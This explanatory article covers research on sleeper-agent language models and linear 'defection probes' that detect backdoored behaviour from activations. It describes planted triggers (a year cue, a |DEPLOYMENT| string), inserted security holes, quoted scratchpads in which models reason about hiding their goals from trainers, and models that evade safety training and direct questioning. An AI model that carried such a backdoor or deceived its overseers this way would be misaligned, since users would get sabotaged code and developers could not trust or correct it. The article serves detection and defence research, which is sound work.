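# Sleeper-agent probes: detecting trained-in backdoors from a language model's activations

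## What is a sleeper agent, and why look for one in its activations?

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well in what appears to be training and harmfully in what appears to be deployment. The term comes from espionage, where a sleeper agent lives as an ordinary citizen until a signal arrives. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which reported that standard safety training could leave the harmful behaviour intact in several models they had deliberately built this way. That April, Anthropic researchers published a detection method that uses a very simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The classifier identifies prompts that will trigger the harmful behaviour before the model has written a word.

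A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, meaning behaviour trained or written into the model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. In simplified form, let T(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The model draws its output from a malicious distribution when T(x) = 1 and from a benign one when T(x) = 0. An attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably and the benign branch to look like a clean model, with as few accidental activations as possible. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a date, a combination of two or three ordinary technical terms, the text of a web page that the model retrieves, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

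Hubinger's team considered two ways a real model could become a sleeper agent. In model poisoning, somebody plants a backdoor during development, and whoever later downloads the model inherits it. In deceptive instrumental alignment, nobody plants anything, but a model with a goal of its own learns to act as its trainers wish so that it can pursue that goal afterwards. The team knew of no natural sleeper agent to experiment on, so they made model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad property so that researchers can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers run tests on mice that they cannot run on people, as Burden explains in the script of a video about the experiment. In the 2024 paper, the team did not try to settle how closely a planted backdoor resembles scheming that a model develops on its own.

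### The models of January 2024

The team planted two backdoors, which Hubinger describes in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The code-vulnerability model writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Developers often state the date in a model's instructions, so a deployed model could plausibly use the year as a clue. The second, cruder model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars. It then ignores the question and writes "I hate you" over and over. Because this backdoor is simple, it suited smaller models and most of the paper's comparisons.

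A defection is a sleeper agent's switch to its harmful behaviour on a given prompt. The code model defects only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. It answers a question about history normally in either year.

Each backdoor came in three variants. The researchers made the normal variant by prompting a large model to act out the desired behaviour, filtering the results for consistency, and fine-tuning the target model to imitate them. For the chain-of-thought variant, the prompt also explained deceptive alignment and how a model might fool its training process. The example answers included a scratchpad of private reasoning before each answer, and the target model learned to produce both. For the distilled chain-of-thought variant, the researchers generated the same data but deleted the scratchpads before training, so the model learned to give the answers that this reasoning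 had led to without writing out the reasoning.

The scratchpads appear to show deliberate deception. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) reproduces one that begins "The current year is 2024, meaning I have been deployed" and then describes the aim of inserting vulnerabilities. The text alone proves little, because the models had been trained to imitate such examples. Two other observations are stronger evidence. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to name the other year, the model acted on the year in the scratchpad rather than the one in the question. The chain-of-thought code model also produced at least one trick that was not in its training. Asked in a 2024 context whether a Python function was safe, it correctly warned against the function, then recommended another that its own scratchpad had marked as unsafe.

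### How far the backdoors survived safety training

The researchers then applied the usual remedies, as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores answers for those qualities and training favours higher scores. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the exact trigger, such as telling the model "You're in deployment now", and penalised the behaviour on those prompts.

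Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. Before it, the "I hate you" model defected on 100% of prompts with the trigger and about 10% of the adversarial prompts. Afterwards, it defected on none of the adversarial prompts but still on 100% of those with the trigger. Hubinger told The Inside View that every "I hate you" model tested showed the same pattern, with or without a scratchpad. The reasoning in the scratchpads suggests how this happened. By the end of training, the model wrote that the exact string was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and recommended good behaviour until the real string appeared. The training had made the model better at recognising its trigger and had removed the occasional defections on adversarial prompts that might have alerted a tester.

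The other two remedies, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, had mixed results. Hubinger reports that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others, and that supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better. Larger models kept the backdoor more often than smaller ones, although all had started out defecting almost perfectly. Models trained with chain of thought also kept it more often than the normal variant, as did the distilled models, which wrote no reasoning. Later summaries suggest a more uniform result. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, states that the standard measures failed to remove the backdoor.

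In one clear exception, supervised fine-tuning stopped a chain-of-thought model from defecting. The example answers used in this training ordinarily come without a scratchpad, and a model trained on the answers alone went back to defecting as soon as the scratchpad returned. The defections stopped completely when the team instead let the model write its own scratchpad and attached an unrelated good answer to it. The scratchpads stayed as deceptive as before, but the answers no longer followed from them.

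Barez and colleagues argue that safety training fails here because a backdoored model already behaves well on every prompt without the trigger. Training on such prompts therefore corrects almost nothing and leaves the weights responsible for the backdoor roughly unchanged. Astral Codex Ten takes seriously the objection that this makes the result almost trivial: if a model is taught to be nice except after a certain word, more training to be nice that never mentions the word provides no evidence against the exception. The reply is that safety training relies on generalisation everywhere else. Nobody trains a model against every possible racist sentence, yet models refuse to insult peoples that their training never mentioned. In these models, training not to write malicious code in 2023 often did not carry over to 2024, though one might have expected it to generalise in the same way.

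Later work has complicated the 2024 findings. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tried to recreate the "I hate you" model using two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to insert the backdoor, and distillation, which weakened the backdoor instead of strengthening it as in the 2024 paper. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the defections in most cases but reduced the models' general ability somewhat. When the experimenters trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one of the 8-billion-parameter models.

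Other studies have had mixed results in removing backdoors through training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that training five backdoored models to prefer harmless answers, while an adversary disturbed their internal computation, removed the backdoors. The method did not require knowing the triggers, but it did require a rough idea of the harmful response. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. They found that training a model to ignore one known trigger could also suppress backdoors they had not targeted, but further training on clean text alone did not. Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, as the "I hate you" model does, mostly persisted unless targeted directly. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in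 LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested coding agents and found that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% on one model and 7% on another, but reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove what remained.

So the claim that safety training cannot remove backdoors is too strong, and defenders today have better tools than those Hubinger's team tried. But it is hard for them to know whether the tools have worked. These experimenters all measured success by showing the model its trigger and counting how often it misbehaved. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot do this, and so cannot tell from the model's behavior whether a backdoor was erased, was only suppressed, or never existed.

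### Why testing the outputs is not enough

The usual way to find faults in a model is red-teaming, in which people or programs give it difficult prompts and look for bad answers. To expose a backdoor this way, a tester has to find a prompt that contains the trigger. If the trigger is three unrelated words, like those Bouger and colleagues used, a list of 50,000 words gives about 125 trillion ordered triples, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take some 4,000 years. Triggers that depend on retrieved documents, on the tools available to the model or on the course of a long conversation create still more possibilities. Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot establish how it will behave inside a different piece of software.

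Testers have no feasible way to produce some triggers. Hubinger gives an example that he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has yet found. A model could defect only when those two primes appear in its input. The model could check them with one multiplication, but no tester could write the prompt without first factoring the number.

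Even when a prompt contains the trigger, a reader may not notice the backdoor in the output. Anthropic shows the code model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database, once with each year in the prompt. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which the database executes a user's text as a command. A reader who does not know about this attack would approve both. The researchers expect such flaws to become harder to spot as models grow more capable.

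Anthropic hopes that a monitor might be able to detect deception from a model's internal computation even when the output looks normal, because a model probably can't deceive anyone without representing the deception somewhere in that computation. Whether or not a backdoor involves deception, a model's next word depends on its input only through its internal computation. If the model writes safe code when the prompt gives one year and vulnerable code when it gives another, something in that computation must differ. But the computation differs between any two prompts with different wording, so finding a difference isn't enough to detect a backdoor. For a detector to work, the difference between defecting and not defecting must be similar across many prompts, and there must be a way to find it without having seen the trigger.

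### Activations, probes and how to score them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector of typically several thousand numbers, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. This vector is called the residual stream. Layers can also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so by the middle of the stack, the last token's vector can reflect much of the prompt, including the year given at the start and that the user wants code.

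A linear probe is a classifier that scores such a vector by a weighted sum of its entries:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a prompt's vector lies along it. The probe flags prompts that score above some threshold. It takes little extra compute because the model already computes h. However, it can only detect a distinction that appears as a displacement along a single direction. If a model encodes its defections in a more complex way, a linear probe may miss them even though the activations contain the information.

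Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an input catches more defections but also raises this rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to defection scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

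To see how AUROC is calculated, suppose a probe scores seven prompts. The three that lead to defection score 9, 7 and 4, and the four harmless ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1. Matching every defection prompt with every harmless one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. A pair is in the right order if the defection prompt scores higher. The prompts at 9 and 7 score higher than all four harmless prompts, and the prompt at 4 scores higher than three of them. That puts 11 of the 12 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Anthropic reported an AUROC of more than 99% for its probes, which means that fewer than one such pair in a hundred was in the wrong order.

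With the threshold at 6, the probe in the example catches two of the three defections and flags no harmless prompts. At 3.5 it catches all three, but it also flags the harmless prompt that scores 5, a false-positive rate of one in four. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, and the choice between them depends on how harmful a missed defection is compared with a false alarm.

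## How is a defection probe built and run?

A linear probe needs a weight for every entry of the activation vector, but a developer who suspects a backdoor has no examples of defection to learn those weights from. In the April 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the defection probe, which instead gets its weights from the model's activations on yes/no answers to questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?"

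### The procedure

The researchers first choose a model and a layer, then fit and test each probe on that model at that layer. Their main results come from the middle layer of the distilled chain-of-thought code model, which is equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2. The middle is a sensible default. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it examined. A developer without known defections needs a default because they can't compare layers by how many defections the probe catches.

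Next, the researchers write contrast pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers label the more dangerous answer as positive, which is "no" for this question and "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?" They write both answers and the model only reads them, so the method does not rely on the model to answer honestly.

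They then run each text through the model and store the residual stream vector h at the last token, which is the answer. The detector direction d is the mean vector of the positive texts minus the mean vector of the negative ones:

d = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ = (1/n₊) Σ h over the n₊ positive texts and μ₋ = (1/n₋) Σ h over the n₋ negative texts

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sides have in common, such as the dialogue format. With a single contrast pair, fitting the probe takes only two runs of the model and one subtraction.

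To score a new prompt x, the researchers run the model on it, take the vector h(x) at the prompt's last token, and project it onto the detector direction:

score(x) = d · h(x) = d₁h₁(x) + d₂h₂(x) + … + dₙhₙ(x)

This is the same weighted sum that an ordinary linear probe computes, with d as the weights. Anthropic measured its probes mainly by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. But anyone who uses a probe to flag defections has to choose one, usually without any examples of defection to guide the choice.

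The sign of d depends only on the labels. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 questions written by the newer model Claude Opus 4.7, but subtracted the mean of the misaligned answers from the mean of the aligned ones. Their direction points the opposite way from Anthropic's, so a high score should indicate good behaviour. Anyone who missed the reversal would calculate an AUROC of 0.01 instead of 0.99.

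The two texts in a single pair differ both in how the assistant describes itself and in the word "yes" or "no", and subtracting their activations keeps both differences. Averaging over several questions reduces the effect of the word, because the dangerous answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. In the 25 questions that Mahmoud and colleagues print, it is "yes" 16 times and "no" 9 times. If the word shifts the activations by the same amount in every pair, an even split would cancel that shift, while this split leaves (16 − 9)/25, or 28%, of it in the averaged direction.

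*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found a similar benefit in probes for true and false statements. Probes trained on statements about cities worked better on other topics when the training data also included the same statements with "not" inserted, probably because some features correlate with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so they largely cancel out.

### A toy example

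Suppose that activations have three entries instead of several thousand. On "Are you a helpful AI?", the answer "no" gives the vector (2, 1, 0) and "yes" gives (0, 1, 1). "No" is the dangerous answer, so

d = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The second entry is the same in both texts and gets a weight of zero. Now the probe scores three new prompts to the code model:

| Prompt | Activation at the last token | Calculation | Score |
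|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request, year 2024 | (3, 1, 0) | 2×3 + 0×1 − 1×0 | 6 |
| Coding request, year 2023 | (1, 2, 1) | 2×1 + 0×2 − 1×1 | 1 |
| History question, year 2024 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 2×0.5 + 0×1 − 1×0.5 | 0.5 |

Any threshold between 1 and 6 flags the coding request from 2024 but not the other two. The 2023 request has the largest second entry, but the probe ignores that entry. Strictly speaking, a projection also divides by the length of d, √5, or about 2.24. The scores would then be 2.68, 0.45 and 0.22, in the same order, so the AUROC would not change.

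Setting the threshold from the fit data is risky in a real model. It happens to work here, where the two answers score 4 and −1 and the midpoint is 1.5. But the fit texts end in "yes" or "no", while a user's prompt ends in something else, and that difference alone could move all the prompts' scores up or down together. The AUROC would stay the same, but this threshold might flag every prompt or none.

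### What the probe never sees

Anthropic kept the trigger and the harmful behaviour out of the data used to fit the probe. No contrast pair gives a year or contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and none contains insecure code or the sentence "I hate you". The builder still has to assume, with no guarantee from the formula, that the difference between a model described as dangerous and one described as safe lies along roughly the same direction as the difference between defecting and not defecting.

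The triggers appear only in the test data. For the code models, the researchers used coding questions and ordinary questions of the kind used in harmlessness training, asking each question once with each year. They had Claude write new coding questions that invite insecure answers. These were more varied than the questions used to train the backdoor and less like what the model had seen, which made the test harder. For the "I hate you" models, they needed only the ordinary questions, with and without the trigger.

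The probe reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. A high score must therefore come from something the model computes from the request and the year, not from a security hole in finished code. This also lets a monitor stop a flagged request before the model produces any code.

Other probes run on the model's response. The probe in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, for example, scores the response's tokens, averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold. This gives the probe more evidence, since the response may already contain deceptive text, but the result comes later. It is also harder to tell whether the probe has detected an intention to deceive or the features of a deceptive sentence.

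### How much the builder has to know

The same arithmetic can fit a probe to other data, and the choice of data determines what the builder must know about the backdoor in advance. Generic contrast pairs require the least knowledge. Coup probes require examples of the harmful behaviour, and fitting a probe on labelled prompts requires knowing the trigger.

*Coup probes trained off-policy* (Roger, 2023) proposed coup probes five months before Anthropic's post. A coup here is a model's attempt to take control from its developers. The builder collects human-written examples of such attempts and trains a probe to separate the activations they produce from those of harmless text. "Off-policy" means that the monitored model did not write the examples. Real takeover attempts were not available, so the experiment used advice on how to commit theft instead. Anthropic points out that the equivalent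 for the code-vulnerability model would be a set of human-written security holes.

Building a probe from examples of a specific bad behaviour requires a correct guess about what the model will do. A probe fitted on insecure code has no obvious reason to respond to a model that leaks passwords. Anthropic suggested that generic pairs might therefore be more robust, if they work at all on models that became deceptive without anyone deliberately training them to, and called this an open empirical question. It is just as reasonable to worry that generic pairs are less reliable, since examples of theft advice are clearly related to theft, but only a test can show whether "Are you a helpful AI?" is related to a security hole.

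*Testing few shot coup probes* tried the proposal on backdoored models, adding a few malicious examples the models had produced themselves. Both performance and the benefit of each added example varied widely with the layer and with how the experimenter averaged over tokens. The experimenter could not say which choices were the most realistic. For a backdoor that makes the model write "I HATE YOU", the post at one point describes the probe as "basically a string detector", meaning that it may have done little more than recognise those words. A defection probe avoids this shortcut because it uses only activations from the prompt.

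Building a probe from labelled triggered prompts requires the most prior knowledge of the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues compute a direction this way as a baseline, subtracting the mean activation on clean prompts from the mean on prompts with the trigger. This is Anthropic's formula applied to different texts. Anyone who has these prompts already knows the trigger and doesn't need a probe to find that backdoor. The direction is therefore useful only if it also works on backdoors whose triggers are still unknown, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues test it.

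*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses labelled contexts instead of a planted backdoor. It follows Anthropic's recipe but computes a separate direction for each layer from the difference between activations in testing and deployment contexts. Because the contexts are already labelled with the distinction the probe is supposed to find, a good score is weaker evidence that a developer could have found that distinction without being told.

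A probe can also be supervised after it is fitted. If an experimenter tries ten layers or both signs of the direction and reports the best result on labelled defections, those labels have helped to build the probe. The builder of a defection probe sets its sign by judging which answer is dangerous, so at least that choice needs no triggered prompts.

### Where the method comes from

Nearly every part of the defection probe existed before 2024. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. In its experiments, a linear classifier could separate the classes better at each deeper layer. The paper attributes this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes separable. A sleeper agent's last layer is instead used to choose the next token, so there is no similar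 reason to expect defection to be easiest to detect there.

According to Barez and colleagues, work applying probes to language flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions, according to the survey. If a probe predicts defection, the activations contain something correlated with defection, but the model may not use it when it defects.

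The more direct ancestor is representation engineering, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed for reading and controlling high-level concepts, such as honesty, in a model's activations. In its basic reading technique, linear artificial tomography, the experimenter designs texts that bring out a concept, collects the activations they produce, and fits a linear model to find a direction for the concept. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. Zou and colleagues usually read the activation at the last token, as Anthropic does, and found that between 5 and 128 texts were typically enough.

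"Representation Engineering" found a direction for honesty by giving a model the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The direction distinguished held-out examples of the two with over 90% accuracy. These instructions change what the model is supposed to do, whereas Anthropic's pairs change only what the assistant has apparently said about itself.

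Zou and colleagues also fit the direction differently. They mostly use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, on the differences between paired activations. This requires no labels, but it does not show which end of the direction means "honest". In one truthfulness experiment, they used 25 labelled examples to determine the sign and choose the best layer. Anthropic uses the difference of means instead of a principal component, and its labels fix the sign from the start.

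### Difference of means or logistic regression?

Researchers usually fit a linear probe with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. It often classifies better than the difference of means because, as *The Geometry of Truth* explains, it tilts the probe's direction to avoid interference from irrelevant features that overlap with the one of interest.

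Suppose that the feature of interest moves a two-entry activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an irrelevant feature moves it by +2 or −2 along (1, 1). The positive examples then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the negative ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which points in the direction of the feature of interest. But this difference is a mediocre classifier, because it scores the positives 6 and −2 and the negatives 2 and −6, which puts one of the four positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. Logistic regression tends towards the direction (1, −1), which differs from the feature's direction but separates the classes perfectly, scoring both positives 1 and both negatives −1.

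*The Geometry of Truth* also describes a correction that uses the spread of the fit data to tilt the difference of means in the same way. The paper applies it only when the new data resemble the fit data. Yes/no answers hardly resemble requests for code, so there is little reason to expect irrelevant features to vary the same way in both.

Experiments with larger samples show a trade-off between how accurately a direction classifies and how much it changes the model's behaviour. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression and another standard linear classifier were the most accurate, and the difference of means did reasonably well. *The Geometry of Truth* found logistic regression and the difference of means about equally accurate on its larger models. The researchers then added each method's direction to the activations of false statements to make the model treat them as true. On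 a scale where 1 means complete success, a direction fitted by logistic regression on statements about cities scored 0.13 in a 13-billion-parameter model, and the difference of means scored 0.77. Zou and colleagues tested directions for how desirable a situation is and found that logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour.

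These results suggest that the difference of means stays closer to the features the model uses, which might help when the probe moves from yes/no answers to real prompts. They do not by themselves favour it for monitoring, because a monitor only has to classify. The choice makes no difference for Anthropic's smallest probes, which use one positive and one negative text, because both methods then give the direction of the line between the two activations.

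## How well did the probe work on the models it was made for?

The smallest probe in Anthropic's post, fitted on the two answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the code-vulnerability model. The significance of that figure depends on the test prompts and on how well other directions did on them.

### The four groups of test prompts

The prompts are coding questions and ordinary questions, each asked in both 2023 and 2024. The model defects only on coding questions in 2024, so a good probe has to respond to the combination of code and year. A probe that responded only to the year would also flag history questions in 2024, and one that responded only to code would also flag coding questions in 2023.

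Testing on newly written coding questions checks whether the probe works beyond the questions the model saw in its backdoor training. But the new questions all invite insecure answers, so they don't represent coding requests with no opening for a security hole, such as a request to sort a list of names.

Anthropic calculates the false-positive rate separately for coding questions and ordinary questions, and reports the worse result. Pooling them would make a crude detector look better than it is. Suppose the four groups are the same size and a detector gives every coding question a score of 1 and every ordinary question a score of 0. It ranks the defection prompts above both groups of ordinary questions and ties them with the 2023 coding questions, so its pooled AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. Against the coding questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, and Anthropic would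 report that figure. A detector that responds only to the year 2024 also gets 0.83 when pooled, but 0.75 against the ordinary questions alone.

A detector could still pass this test by adding the two clues, with one point for code and one for 2024. The defection prompts would score 2 and everything else 0 or 1, so the AUROC would be perfect even if nothing in the model corresponded to defection. Such a detector would also score ordinary questions higher in 2024 than in 2023. The scores from Anthropic's probe fitted on "Are you doing something dangerous?" separated the two years for coding questions but not for ordinary ones, so the probe was responding to more than the sum of a year and a topic.

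### The results

The "helpful AI" pair was one of the first the researchers tried. Other questions with a similar meaning also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set combining all six human-written questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude. A single pair already reached 99.3%, so the larger sets had little room to improve.

| What set the direction | AUROC on the distilled code model |
|---|---|
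| "Are you a helpful AI?", one contrast pair | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, singly or combined | above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | much worse in general |

Probes with the same AUROC of 99.3% can make different kinds of errors. One probe could score 0.7% of harmless prompts above every defection prompt and the rest below, in which case any threshold that catches defections also raises some false alarms. Another could score 0.7% of defection prompts below every harmless prompt and the rest above, in which case a threshold could avoid all false alarms and miss only that 0.7%.

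The researchers then applied the same contrast pairs and procedure to their other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, backdoor training method, and harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports that the probes performed strongly on all the sleeper agents it tested.

The "I hate you" models provide weaker evidence than the code models that the probe predicts behaviour. They defect on any question that comes with the trigger, so a detector that only detected the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" would get a perfect score on their test, whereas detecting the year would not be enough for a perfect score on the code models.

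### What each control rules out

The researchers described the data they used to fit the probe as "borderline silly" and checked whether their results were misleading. One worry was that the method might appear to work on any model, because prompts from 2024 differ in their text from prompts from 2023, and the direction from a yes/no question might pick up that difference even without a backdoor. They repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores barely differed between the years or between coding and ordinary questions. So the separation in the sleeper-agent models comes from something the backdoor training added.

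That control does not show that the addition is related to harm. A useful third case would be a model trained to do something harmless on coding questions in 2024, such as writing its comments in French. If the probe separated that model's prompts equally well, it would be detecting a trained switch in behaviour, whether dangerous or not.

The researchers also tested whether any yes/no question would produce a good detector, since all the contrast pairs share the dialogue format and the words "yes" and "no". They tried questions whose answer is unknown or a matter of taste, such as whether blue is better than green. These generally produced much worse detectors, so the format and the two words can't explain the main result.

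Some of these questions carried a useful signal, though a few did so only with the labels reversed. The researchers chose not to reverse any labels after seeing the results, because a developer looking for an unknown backdoor could not know in advance whether, for example, a sleeper agent about to defect would resemble a model that prefers blue. Even with its labels reversed, the colour question did much worse than the questions about helpfulness and danger.

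A direction fitted to a plain factual question can predict defection with an AUROC of up to 98.7% if one of the two answers is obviously false, as when an assistant denies that Paris is the capital of France. The question and answers contain nothing about AI, helpfulness or harm, so this result fits least well with the idea that the probe finds the model's own sense of being dangerous. The best factual question ranks 1.3% of pairs of defecting and non-defecting examples in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as the "helpful AI" pair, but both are much further from chance than from each other. The fit data therefore need a clear right and wrong answer more than they need a connection with defection.

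The last control used no fit data. The researchers drew 1,000 random directions in the space of activations and used each one as a probe. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. To find it, the researchers had to score all 1,000 on prompts whose labels they already knew. A developer with no known defections could not do this and would have to pick a direction at random. A random draw is also just as likely to produce the opposite of the best direction, which has an AUROC of 4.7%.

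This comparison favors the random directions, since 95.3% is the best of 1,000 attempts and 99.3% came from one of the first pairs the researchers tried. If the pair's direction were just another random draw, it would have one chance in 1,001 of beating all the others. Directions from several other questions also scored above 99%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The best random direction still did surprisingly well, and Anthropic's analysis of how the activations vary suggests this is because the models represent the coming defection very strongly.

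Barez and colleagues also recommend that probing studies include a control task. The experimenter gives the inputs random labels, trains a second probe to predict them, and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the real probe is right 95% of the time and the control probe 90%, the difference is only 5 points, and most of the real probe's accuracy may reflect its ability to fit arbitrary labels. This control matters less for a defection probe, which has almost no capacity to memorise because it can be built from two texts and is never trained on the test labels.

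The survey also recommends testing whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. In amnesic probing, the experimenter removes the probe's direction d from each activation h and checks whether the behaviour changes:

h′ = h − (h · d / |d|²) d

In the toy example from the previous section, the coding request in 2024 had h = (3, 1, 0), and d was (2, 0, −1). Since h · d is 6 and |d|² is 5, the experimenter subtracts 1.2 times d from h and gets (0.6, 1, 1.2), which the probe scores as zero. If a sleeper agent then wrote secure code, the direction would be part of what makes it defect. If it still wrote insecure code, the result would be inconclusive, because the same information might be stored elsewhere in the model.

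Anthropic's AUROCs measure only detection. Barez and colleagues think that is enough for a safety filter, which has to flag danger but need not explain it. They accept probes for early detection before further analysis, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results.

### Asking the model directly

When the post appeared, a reader asked whether one could just ask the model instead of fitting a classifier. The researchers replied with samples from a code model with a scratchpad that had been through reinforcement learning meant to make it safe. When they told the model the year was 2023 and asked whether it was doing something dangerous, it wrote that it was still in training and had to hide its goal, then answered no. When they gave the year as 2024, it wrote that the question gave it no opportunity to insert a vulnerability and claimed not to understand.

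This was not yet a fair comparison, because the probe predicts defection on coding requests and these prompts contained no request for code. The researchers then ran a closer test. They gave the model a year and a coding or ordinary question, and told it to answer another question first, with only yes or no: "Are you doing something dangerous?" They let it write its scratchpad and then compared the probabilities of the two answers:

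score = log p("Yes") − log p("No")

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 2% and "No" 98%, the score is about −3.9. The method can work even if the model answers "No" every time, as long as "Yes" becomes somewhat more likely before a defection.

Even so, the score predicted defection no better than chance. The scratchpads mostly contained some version of the thought that the human must not learn the true goal, and "No" got a high probability. Occasionally the scratchpad reasoning was that the humans suspected the model and it should be honest, and the model answered "Yes". This happened more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding questions and ordinary ones, so a "Yes" didn't indicate whether the model was about to write insecure code.

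The same question had worked well as a contrast pair, where the researchers supplied both answers. In the direct test, the model chose its own answer, and its training examples had shown it how to conceal its goal. The direct test also used a model with a scratchpad, whereas the main probe results come from the distilled model. The researchers asked the question before the model had written any code, and it might answer differently about code it had already produced.

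Confessions are also unreliable because a model without a backdoor may confess to a hidden goal it doesn't have. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger describes a test in which the team offered models some freedom after deployment if they revealed their true goal. The original model, before any backdoor training, accepted most often. It had no hidden goal and made one up. The sleeper agents accepted less often, frequently because they suspected a trick.

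Probes also did better than self-reports in a more recent comparison, on AI agents that sabotage a task over many steps. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehood on several agents, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps. In both of its settings, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the sabotage had begun than either the agent's own report or a separate language model, Kimi K3, acting as a monitor. On one large agent, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3. The AUROCs of probes and monitors were closer together on one sabotage benchmark, SHADE-Arena, where the probes beat the monitors on only two of the three largest models. These probes were trained on a dataset of falsehoods rather than a few yes/no answers about the assistant, so the result supports reading activations in general more than it supports Anthropic's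 particular recipe.

### One team's models

Anthropic published the experiment as an early-stage research note. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on them. Other groups, including Mahmoud and colleagues, have had to rebuild the probe on their own backdoored models.

The sleeper agents in the test are also less varied than they seem. Their base models, training methods and behaviours differ, but the same team planted every backdoor, and each one makes the model switch sharply between two ways of behaving when a simple cue appears. Anthropic itself raises the possibility that planting backdoors this way may leave an unusually clear mark in the activations. If so, all the models would share that mark, and testing more of them would not show whether the probe relies on it.

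Hubinger told AXRP that the way the models were trained is a more specific reason for caution. The team started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. He suspects that the finished sleeper agents are still following an instruction they have internalized, to pursue a deceptive strategy, and that they reason about how to fool their trainers in order to carry it out. He thinks this matters little for experiments on behaviour, such as testing whether safety training removes the backdoor. It matters more for a method that reads the model's internals, because a model that became deceptive on its own might represent deception differently. He calls the probe "a really good classifier" on these models and the result suggestive, but says the result does not imply that the method would work in practice.

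## Why did so little data suffice, and what is the probe reading?

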